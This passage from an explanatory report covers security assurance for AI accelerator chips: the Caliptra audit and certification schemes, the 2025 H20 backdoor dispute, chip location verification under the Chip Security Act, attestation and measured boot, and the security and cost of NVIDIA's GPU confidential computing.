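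Kisliakov and colleagues also report that most of Caliptra's firmware is written in a way that prevents common memory errors, but hundreds of passages switch off some of that protection. The consultants couldn't check them all one by one, so they concentrated on those that an attacker could reach. They also considered Caliptra's software defences against fault injection incomplete and recommended sensors in a future version of the hardware. They listed an open problem with restarts as a recommendation rather than a finding, so it isn't in the table of 26 findings, and a buyer who looked only at the number of fixed findings would miss it.

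The number of findings is also a poor guide to how many flaws remain. There is a simple way to estimate this if two reviewers work separately. Suppose that one finds a flaws, the other finds b, and c of them are the same. If all flaws are equally easy to find, the second reviewer should catch about the same share of the first reviewer's flaws as of all the flaws, so

c/a ≈ b/N, and N ≈ ab/c

where N is the total. If the reviewers find 15 and 12 flaws with 9 in common, N is about 20. They have found 18 between them, so about two remain. If only 3 are in common, N is about 60 and 36 remain. Real flaws aren't equally easy to find, and both reviewers will tend to miss the hardest ones, so the estimate is usually too low. It would still be more informative than the bare count, and review companies could easily publish it.

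The audit covers Caliptra as it was in October 2023. A company that builds Caliptra into an accelerator adds its own wiring and firmware and probably uses a later version, so the finished design needs its own review.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What do testers examine? | Who tests? | Is there a pass mark? | What can the public see? | What about updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module | An accredited laboratory; a US and Canadian programme reviews its report | Yes, for each of four levels | The certificate entry and security policy | The certificate covers named versions, so the vendor must submit changes |
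| Common Criteria, including EUCC | The claims in a security target | A licensed laboratory; a certification body reviews its work | Yes, but the vendor or a profile sets the claims | The certificate, a report and usually the security target | A changed product needs an assessment of the changes or a new evaluation |
| S.A.F.E. | Firmware, and sometimes hardware | An approved review company | No | A short report, if the vendor agrees | Reviewers can examine the changes in each release |
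| S.A.F.E. with S.O.L.I.D. | The same, plus minimum requirements | An approved review company | Yes, but reviewers can justify exceptions | A short report, if the vendor agrees | As for S.A.F.E. |

### Do certificates come too late?

Critics say that certificates arrive long after the product and do not cover the newest attacks. The H100, for example, received its certificate 29 months after it joined the "under test" list, when NVIDIA was already selling two newer generations of GPU. The certificate also provides no evidence about the chip's resistance to Rowhammer, because its requirements date from 2012 and researchers first described Rowhammer in 2014.

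The government's review explains only part of the delay, because at least 17 of the 29 months passed before the laboratory submitted its report. NIST says it has no detailed information about a module before then. The Vera module took only about three months from entering NIST's queue to getting its certificate. A vendor that prepares well can probably avoid much of the wait, but the laboratory will still be testing one version while the engineers write the next.

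A certificate that covers only one firmware version can make customers less secure. Suppose a vendor fixes a serious flaw the week after getting a certificate. A government office that may use only certified versions has to choose between breaking its rules and running firmware with a known flaw. The vendor can ask for a quick review of the fix, but the office is exposed until that review is finished. Reviewing every release, as S.A.F.E. allows, is a better approach to firmware.

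Critics also say these schemes miss threats specific to AI models, which is largely true today. FIPS 140-3 does not cover the weights, and S.O.L.I.D.'s side-channel protections apply to the root of trust, not to the circuits that multiply weights. A chip certificate also cannot reveal a backdoor that someone trained into the model.

But all of these gaps except the last can be avoided. A Common Criteria security target can cover any asset, so it could include the claim that one tenant can't read or change another's model weights. A group of cloud companies could write that claim into a profile for accelerators and buy only chips that meet it. Laboratories already know how to measure emissions and inject faults, though testing a chip as large as the H100 in depth would be expensive.

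Fixed, repeatable tests are also useful. Attackers can use known techniques against a chip that accepts unsigned firmware or encrypts data incorrectly, and a fixed test catches such errors in every product for roughly the same effort. Fixed tests make products easier to compare too, since modules with the same FIPS level met the same requirements. Two S.A.F.E. reports with no open issues are harder to compare because one team of reviewers may have been more skilled or had more time. It seems reasonable for a buyer to require a certificate for the cryptography and a recent review of the firmware, and to ask separately about attacks on the weights.

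## Can a government or buyer verify a foreign AI chip?

Certificates and reviews are useful to a buyer who broadly trusts the manufacturer, but much less useful to a government that suspects a foreign manufacturer of hiding a backdoor, a secret way to reach or control a chip. China accused NVIDIA of roughly this in 2025, and the dispute involved very little technical evidence.

### The H20 dispute

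NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market in late 2023, reducing its performance to comply with US export controls. 德正 (2025) reports in Deutsche Welle that the chip has 15% to 30% of the H100's performance and brought in 80% of NVIDIA's revenue in China. The US government banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), CAC told the company to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. CAC gave two reasons: US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely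 was mature. Neither is evidence about the H20, since a company can have a mature technology without building it into a particular product. In its statement, CAC named no specific flaw and cited no test.

NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. In August, it argued in a longer blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that any hidden control would sooner or later help hackers. The post recommends "rigorous internal testing" and "independent validation" but includes no results from either. The newspaper People's Daily had asked for "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. NVIDIA's general argument against backdoors does not provide such proof. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, then claimed that a hardware backdoor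 could shut NVIDIA's chips down remotely, but nobody demonstrated this in public.

The Chinese authorities acted against the H20 without waiting for proof of a backdoor. By 12 August they had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging its use, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Ten days later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, again said that the chip had no backdoor.

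Those notices do not prove that CAC had found anything. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and it does not start a formal cybersecurity review like the one the US memory maker Micron failed in May 2023, after less than two months. There were also commercial reasons to discourage the H20. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism grew after US officials called it a fourth-generation chip and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth.

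### What test could have settled it?

If NVIDIA's accusers were right that an H20 can be shut down remotely, they could have proved it easily by doing it once in front of witnesses. The witnesses would need to check that the command worked through the chip and not through the server's ordinary management software.

If NVIDIA was right, no equally simple demonstration could have shown it. A laboratory could have bought H20 servers through normal channels, recorded all their network traffic for several months, and then disconnected them from the internet. An H20 can reach the internet only through its server, so the recording would have included any messages it sent. If the chips kept working while disconnected, they did not depend on regular permission from NVIDIA. If they sent nothing unexplained while connected, they probably weren't routinely reporting their location. Neither side published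 such a test.

But a kill switch that waits for a secret signal would do nothing throughout the test. As with the hardware trojans described earlier, a tester has practically no chance of guessing a long trigger. The value of a clean result depends on how likely the test was to find a backdoor if there was one. Suppose that a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance of a backdoor, and that the test finds 80% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a backdoor is

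(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

If the test finds only 5% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 10% to 9.5%. A government that starts at 50% will still be at about 17% after a clean result from the better test, so two governments can accept the same result and still disagree about the chip. Laboratories can estimate a test's detection rate by planting their own backdoors, as the Bochum researchers did when they altered chip layouts, but a hostile state would presumably hide one better.

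More evidence from the manufacturer would help, though each kind leaves a gap:

| Evidence | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Inspectors can look for undocumented functions and prove how particular circuits behave | Whether the factory made the chip from those files |
| Firmware source code | Reviewers can look for remote commands and location reports | Whether the chip runs that code, unless reviewers can build it themselves and get an identical file |
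| Samples | A laboratory can watch real chips run, then compare their circuits with the layout | Rare triggers, and any chips outside the sample |
| An independent laboratory | Someone with no stake in the sale chooses the samples and the tests | Whether both governments trust the laboratory |

These provide much stronger evidence in combination. Source code, for example, is poor evidence if nobody can match it to the firmware on a chip. The samples should also come from ordinary customers' orders, because a dishonest manufacturer would send the laboratory clean ones.

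NVIDIA has obvious reasons not to give its designs to a Chinese state laboratory, since a leak would benefit its Chinese competitors. A laboratory in a third country, with observers from both sides, might have been acceptable. But it could only have reported that its methods found no backdoor in the versions of the H20 it tested.

Even that conclusion is temporary, because firmware updates can change what the chip does. The H100, which is from the same generation as the H20, checks for NVIDIA's signature before running new firmware. This check blocks firmware from anyone else, but NVIDIA could later sign an update that reports the chip's location or limits what it can do. NVIDIA argues that optional software that customers know about and control is not a backdoor, which is a fair distinction. A suspicious government will reply that its data centres can't inspect closed firmware, and that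 refusing updates means going without security fixes.

### China's list of approved chips

China has begun to approve its own AI chips. On 26 May 2026, two state-backed evaluation centres published a list of nine domestic chips for training and running models. All nine passed at Level I, and the results are valid for three years. MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026) identifies the centres as the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. The seven makers it lists are Huawei's HiSilicon, Alibaba's T-Head, Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads.

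The announcement's title refers to "Safety and Reliability Evaluation Results", and "reliability" here includes whether the developer can keep supplying the chip. The centres' 2023 guide to these evaluations, written for processors, operating systems and databases, also covers the developer's core technology and its ability to keep developing and supplying the product. These concerns are sensible for a country under export controls, because a chip that no foreign government can cut off may be a safer purchase for a Chinese ministry than an H20, even if it is easier to hack. But a single level combines these judgements, so a buyer can't tell from "Level I" how well a chip resisted attack, or whether anyone measured its emissions or disturbed its voltage.

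The list also serves industrial policy. According to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026), it extends the Information Technology Application Innovation (Xinchuang) procurement policy to AI computing. Tom's Hardware's *China certifies nine domestic AI chips for government procurement* notes that Xinchuang had previously focused on replacing Intel and AMD processors and Oracle databases in government systems, and that approval for Xinchuang's own procurement list is separate.

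Buyers also should not treat the results as passes under T/CSAC 024—2025, the association standard for data centre accelerators. That standard took effect two days after the list came out, and approval under one scheme does not show whether a chip would pass the other.

In *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*, Li (2026) identifies the two Huawei entries as the Ascend 310 and Ascend 910. Huawei has sold several versions of the 910, so a buyer should check which one the centres evaluated. Li also notes that two well-known makers, Cambricon and Kunlunxin, are missing. Their absence may not mean much, since Cambricon was on the Xinchuang list in December 2025, and Tom's Hardware cites an anonymous source who told the South China Morning Post that companies choose whether to submit their chips.

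### What does the United States check?

US officials, by contrast, trust NVIDIA's chips but want to know where they go. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a Reuters review that found Chinese projects and equipment deals worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) tied to restricted NVIDIA processors. The total includes planned investments as well as finished installations, so it doesn't measure how many chips smugglers have delivered.

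The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is the main attempt to deal with this, and it was one of the proposals behind CAC's complaint. A version from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" on every covered chip before export. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 instead requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The committee's vote was 42–0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

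The newer wording allows much more than tracking. The options in the House Rules Committee's earlier *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) included regular audits at the customer's site, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, and location checks over the internet. On-site audits are still in the March text, so a chip could comply without any new function inside it. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes a good practical objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones, so a dishonest owner might have time to move the evidence. Rehman also objects to the deadline, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

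The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters had been trying since at least July to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House Rules Committee, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defence bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days.

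In January 2026 the US Commerce Department allowed case-by-case licences for selling chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China, provided that an independent US laboratory first confirmed the chip's performance. The laboratory tests the finished chip to see whether it is weak enough to export, but doesn't search it for backdoors. A wary Chinese buyer might even see testing in an American laboratory as another chance for tampering.

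Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Department of Defense to write physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI systems it buys, including protection against tampering and supply chain risks, and to apply them to contractors. The section sets no laboratory test for chips, and it protects the US military as a customer, so it offers no assurance to a foreign buyer of an American accelerator.

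### How to check where a chip is

The most developed method works by timing. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs a reply with its own secret key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose that a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur and a landmark there gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 25 through optical fibre, where light is slower.

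A quick reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may come from a smuggled chip or from a chip that is where it should be but on a congested network. The delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the obvious way to cheat is to extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the landmark. The check therefore depends on how well the chip is protected against the physical attacks described earlier.

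A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. The regulator knows that the chip has stopped responding, but not whether it is in China, broken or in a warehouse. A chip can also stay where it should be while someone in China rents it over the internet. Shepardson and Freifeld cite a former White House official who says the defence bill would address remote access separately, by requiring licences for it.

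Verifying a chip's location would not cost much. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, that the firmware update would cost under $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, far less than the chips are worth. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

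*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious. It finds that timing checks are feasible and more robust than other ways to track chips remotely, but that they have a "non-trivial" cost and serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends combining them with physical inspections, so that inspectors can follow up when a chip doesn't reply. This seems the right approach, because timing checks can confirm a chip's location but can't find a chip that has disappeared.

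### Enforcement tool or backdoor?

Supporters expect location checks to let the United States approve more chip exports with less risk, because officials could check where the chips ended up. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* argues that officials must currently either restrict sales broadly, which pushes customers towards Chinese chips, or approve sales and accept more smuggling.

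The same page calls it a myth that the bill requires a kill switch, and says that the bill "explicitly forbids" one. The first claim is right, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. A manufacturer could still add either voluntarily, so a buyer worried about hidden controls would want an actual ban.

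In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer argues that tracking would create new vulnerabilities and impose large costs on trusted American companies while doing little to stop smuggling. He prefers vetting customers better and overseeing resellers more closely. Any code that answers outside messages gives attackers something new to probe, and the records of thousands of chips' locations would also be a tempting target.

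NVIDIA's blog post compares built-in controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor that let officials read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and distrust of the backdoor discouraged people from using it. The comparison is a stronger argument against kill switches than against timing checks, which don't need to read a customer's data or control the chip. The risk depends on how narrowly engineers build the feature, because code that can only sign a short reply is much easier to review than general remote management software.

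The second argument is about trust, and the H20 dispute supports it. CAC cited American proposals for tracking chips as a reason to suspect the H20, which NVIDIA said had no tracking feature. The H20 was an odd chip to suspect, because NVIDIA had permission to sell it in China, where a check meant to keep chips out of the country would have little use. But the proposals could damage trust in the chip without CAC showing that the feature existed. Transformer notes that foreign governments might turn to suppliers such as Huawei if they came to distrust tracked American chips.

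There is less doubt that manufacturers could add location checks than the industry's public statements suggest. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA hasn't confirmed his account. In December 2025, though, the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in.

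Some critics also fear that a location check would be only the first step, and Foster does plan to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. Unlike a timing check, a licence requirement would give someone other than the owner a say in whether the chip works, which is much closer to what CAC accused NVIDIA of building. A foreign buyer could reasonably accept a timing check and refuse a licence requirement, but would need access to the firmware to be sure which one was in the chip.

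## How does a chip prove what software it is running?

A buyer who has read a chip's firmware still can't tell whether a particular chip is running it. The chip can provide that evidence through attestation, a signed report that proves a device's identity and measurements to a distant party. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of software or settings, which the device records before using them. Changing a single bit of the software produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second program with the same hash.

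### From a secret to a signed report

The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret, usually by setting fuses, tiny components that a factory can change only once. When the power comes on, the chip runs the permanent code in its ROM. The ROM code measures the next program and then starts it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on until the chip is ready for work. The chip then signs the measurements with a key derived from its secret. A verifier, usually a program on another computer, checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values the manufacturer has published for approved software.

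Each measurement has to happen before the program starts, because a malicious program could otherwise record the hash of a clean one. Nothing measures the ROM code, so the verifier has to trust it. The ROM code and the secret are therefore part of the chip's root of trust.

Many chips also build the measurements into the signing key. Under a standard called DICE, the chip combines its secret with the hash of the first replaceable program and derives a new key from the result. If someone replaces that program, the chip derives a different key, so the replacement can't sign reports with the original program's key.

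### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot refuses to run code that lacks an approved signature. Measured boot lets the code run but records its hash.

Suppose version 5 of a chip's firmware has a serious flaw and version 6 fixes it. The manufacturer signed both, so secure boot accepts both unless the chip has rollback protection. Measured boot doesn't stop version 5 from running, but it records a different hash for each version, so a verifier who requires version 6 can refuse to send secrets to a chip that reports the hash of version 5. However, measured boot protects only people who check the reported hash, so without secure boot, the chip would run malicious firmware and anyone who didn't check would be unprotected.

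NVIDIA's H100 uses both. In the chain of small processors that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, the first checks its own firmware and then the second's. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks the first processor's firmware. The second processor's firmware normally comes with the driver, so NVIDIA can change it in an ordinary driver release.

### Many measurements in one register

A chip has a limited number of protected registers for its measurements, so it combines several measurements in one register with this rule:

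M_new = H(M_old || H(component))

M_old is the register's current value, H is the hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. The register starts at zero when the chip restarts. Software can add to it with this rule but can't overwrite it.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye (SHA-384, a common choice, produces 96 hexadecimal digits), so this toy version of the rule uses two-digit numbers. The new value is the last two digits of 7 × M_old + h, where h is the component's hash. In the approved boot, the hashes are 12 for the bootloader, 45 for the firmware and 30 for the settings. Someone then changes the firmware, and its hash becomes 46.

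| Step | Register in the approved boot | Register with changed firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Add the bootloader | 12 | 12 |
| Add the firmware | 29 | 30 |
| Add the settings | 33 | 40 |

The settings are identical in both boots, but the final values differ because each value depends on everything before it. The order also matters, so adding the settings before the firmware in the approved boot would have given 43 instead.

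The changed firmware can't remove its own entry, because the bootloader recorded it before the firmware ran. It could try to cancel the entry out by adding another entry. This is easy with the toy rule, since settings with a hash of 23 would take the register from 30 to 33. With SHA-384, an attacker would need around 2³⁸⁴ attempts.

The verifier can tell from a final value of 40 that something changed, but not what. The device therefore also sends a log of the hashes, in this case 12, 46 and 30, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check that it gives the signed value. The log needs no protection of its own. If an attacker changed the 46 in the log to 45, the calculation would give 33 instead of the signed 40.

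### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design that applies these ideas. Its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes a block with its own processor, ROM and cryptographic circuits that companies can build into larger data centre chips. Caliptra checks and measures its own firmware, stores measurements of the rest of the chip's software, and signs reports about both. In the original version, the rest of the chip handled its own secure boot, but version 2 added a mode in which Caliptra controls that too.

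The chip stores its secret in fuses, encrypted. When the power comes on, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the secret, uses it to derive an identity key and immediately erases the decrypted copy. Caliptra also uses the state of the debug ports to derive the keys for its firmware, so a chip with its debug ports open can't sign as a locked one.

Someone could copy the chip's secret at the factory. To protect against this, Caliptra lets the owner add random numbers to the fuses after delivery. The chip uses these numbers to derive a second identity that the thief can't reproduce. The owner still has to register this identity carefully, because the thief could impersonate the chip during registration.

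Some chips can also store a hash of the owner's signing key in their fuses. Caliptra then loads its own firmware only if both the manufacturer and the owner have signed it. This partly addresses a government's fear of a hostile update, although the manufacturer still designs the rest of the chip.

Caliptra can update its firmware without restarting the machine, so a chip's history matters. Suppose version B has a flaw, and two chips are both running version C. One went straight from A to C, while the other ran B in between, when an attacker might have used the flaw to tamper with something else on the chip. A report on the current firmware would be the same for both. Caliptra therefore keeps one set of registers for the current firmware and a cumulative set for everything since the last full restart. Version B could have altered measurements that Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory, but it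 couldn't have erased its own entry in the cumulative register, so a verifier who replays the log will see that B ran.

Before Caliptra's main firmware starts, its ROM can store only eight measurements from the rest of the chip. If the chip sends more, the specification requires the manufacturer to disable attestation until the next full restart. This is inconvenient, but it prevents Caliptra from signing a report that omits a component.

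Caliptra began at the Open Compute Project, and its code is now at CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a slide presentation with the same title as the specification, explains that anyone can contribute to the design or build it into a chip, but a committee of the four founding companies (AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA) decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. Any two of them can therefore block a change. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the hardware design in October 2025, with encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. NCC Group's 2023 audit covered an earlier version.

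It is much harder to find out which AI accelerators contain Caliptra. The announcement of version 2.1 doesn't name any, and a seat on the committee doesn't commit a company to using the design in a particular product. AMD advertises secure boot and DICE attestation for its MI350 accelerators, but other roots of trust can provide both. Axiado says it has integrated Caliptra in one of its chips, but that chip manages a server's security rather than running AI models. There doesn't seem to be a confirmed public example of an accelerator that ships with Caliptra, so a buyer who wants one should ask the vendor to state the exact product and Caliptra version in writing.

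### Checking an NVIDIA GPU

Suppose a model developer rents an H100 GPU and wants to hide its model's weights from the cloud company. It uploads the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on its own server. The software that will use the weights runs in a confidential virtual machine, which the host's processor protects from the cloud company's software. Before releasing the key, the developer needs to know that both the virtual machine and the GPU are in an approved state.

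Gu and colleagues describe how a verifier checks an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA gives each GPU a unique identity key at the factory, and the GPU derives a separate attestation key from its secret and its firmware measurements. Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. A hostile driver could forge a whole chain ending in its own root certificate, so the verifier replaces the root with a copy it already has. The verifier also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

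The verifier then requests a report. An attacker might have saved a genuine report from before they changed the firmware, so the request should include a nonce, a random number that the verifier has never used before. The device has to sign the nonce along with the report, and an old report can't contain the new nonce. NVIDIA's GPUs use a communication standard called SPDM, which provides a 32-byte nonce for this purpose. CHIPS Alliance describes the same check for Caliptra.

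The H100's report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference manifests for those versions and checks their signatures. These manifests list the allowed hashes, which the verifier compares with the records. If any record doesn't match, the GPU fails verification. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

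NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how the company's remote attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the host processor's report on the confidential virtual machine. Once the virtual machine passes, the developer can send it the model's decryption key. The developer should encrypt this key so that only the virtual machine in the report can decrypt it. Otherwise, an attacker could present a genuine report and have the key sent to a different machine. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

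NVIDIA says this exchange typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests. But if a machine has been running for a month, the developer's evidence about it is a month old, unless they have asked for another report since.

NVIDIA makes the GPU, issues its certificates, publishes the reference values and offers the service that checks the GPU against them. A passing result is therefore good evidence that the GPU is genuine and started with NVIDIA-approved firmware. This is what a customer who distrusts the cloud company needs, but it does little for a government that distrusts NVIDIA.

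### Why the GPU needs a TEE in the host processor

Prompts and weights usually pass through the host's memory on their way to the GPU, and in an ordinary set-up the cloud company can read that memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing therefore works only alongside a TEE in the host processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. These encrypt the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software doesn't have.

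The virtual machine and the GPU still have to communicate over PCIe, which the attacker may control. When the GPU starts, it agrees on a master secret with the driver inside the virtual machine. On an H100, the two sides derive 44 separate keys from this secret for different types of traffic. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the sender encrypts the data and puts it in an unprotected buffer. The receiver then collects the data and decrypts it. A counter that goes up with every message stops an attacker from resending old messages.

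The GPU also blocks the host from reading its memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading every position in the 16 MB address range that contains the registers. With confidential computing off, about 8% of the reads returned a nonzero value. With it on, only 0.02% did, but that was still 1,042 positions. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of the registers do.

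The protection on PCIe had gaps too. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left most of the surrounding data readable, including pointers that mark the next command. An attacker who changed these pointers could make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The timing of large transfers also revealed information about their size. These findings don't give an attacker a way to read the weights. The team reported them to NVIDIA.

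A flaw in the host's TEE would be far more serious. The confidential virtual machine holds the prompts and weights before the GPU gets them and has full control over the GPU's configuration, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine doesn't need to attack the GPU.

### Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000. Its biggest improvement over Hopper is in using several GPUs together.

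Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt this traffic. A customer can send the data through the host instead, which is much slower. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes how a customer on Hopper can also rent the whole group of connected GPUs and treat the links between them as private. This is safe only if nobody taps the links, and it wastes money if the customer needs just two GPUs.

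Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs. On a B300 server, the cloud company can divide eight GPUs into protected groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two customers' virtual machines at once, each with two GPUs, and each detected only its own GPUs. In a two-GPU group, data moved between the GPUs at 510 GB/s.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Access to GPU memory | The GPU blocks the host | The GPU blocks the host |
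| Encryption of GPU memory | No | Sources disagree |
| Encryption of NVLink | No | Yes, on the B200 and B300 |
| Several GPUs for one customer | Through the host, or a whole group of connected GPUs | Groups of up to eight |

Attestation of these groups of GPUs is incomplete. The cloud company's software sets up the switches between the GPUs, but the evidence that the customer can check covers neither that software nor the switches' routing tables. A customer with one GPU doesn't depend on the software that sets up the switches or on their routing tables.

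Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the B100 does, but the team couldn't get one to test. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also describe data as encrypted in GPU memory, but leave memory out of their list of where encryption happens. Yin and Wang say that the GPU only controls access to its memory, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100.

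In its account of Blackwell, NVIDIA mentions encrypting NVLink and transfers from the host, but doesn't say whether GPU memory is encrypted. Speed tests can't settle the question either, because hardware can encrypt memory with little delay. Until NVIDIA documents otherwise for the exact GPU model, a cautious customer should assume that anyone who bypasses the access controls or probes the memory can read the weights.

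The generation after Blackwell extends the protected area again. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections between 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

### What does confidential computing cost?

Arithmetic on the GPU is almost as fast as before. In Yin and Wang's tests on a B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication. A single program could send data to the GPU at only 11 GB/s instead of 55 GB/s, and speeds on the H200 and B200 were similar.

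Confidential computing slows small operations the most because it adds a fixed delay to each one. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one piece of work to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds with confidential computing on and 3.45 with it off. They then simulated one step of a language model, in which the processor submits about 181 pieces of work. The step took 2.4 times as long with confidential computing, but only 4% longer when they bundled all the work into one submission.

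This explains why the published costs differ so much:

| Source | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Llama2 7B | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, tuned | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Standard SGLang server software, without bundling | 35–39% |
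| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B with a limited rate of requests | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, default settings | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B, default settings | 28% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but only two of its 14 test settings reached that figure. The average loss was 3.9%, which is still small. Yin and Wang measured much larger losses on the same type of GPU, probably because they used smaller models and unmodified server software. A small model finishes each step quickly, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

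Customers can recover much of the loss by changing settings. Many servers start preparing the next step while they are still copying the results of the last one. Confidential computing prevents this overlap, so attempting it only adds delay. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost throughput for Qwen3.6-27B by turning off the overlap feature. They also cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B onto the GPU from 287 to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights through several channels at once.

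Training is harder to speed up. Asad and Grunseid attribute its entire slowdown to encrypting the results that GPUs constantly exchange, and bundling the work doesn't reduce that traffic.

These figures deserve some caution. Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once. They work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and both companies have a commercial interest in confidential computing. But Yin and Wang published unflattering results as well as good ones, and their explanation matches Asad and Grunseid's measurements. A customer should expect a loss of a few per cent from a well-tuned service, but should test their own workload before signing a contract, because a poor configuration can make the loss ten times as large.

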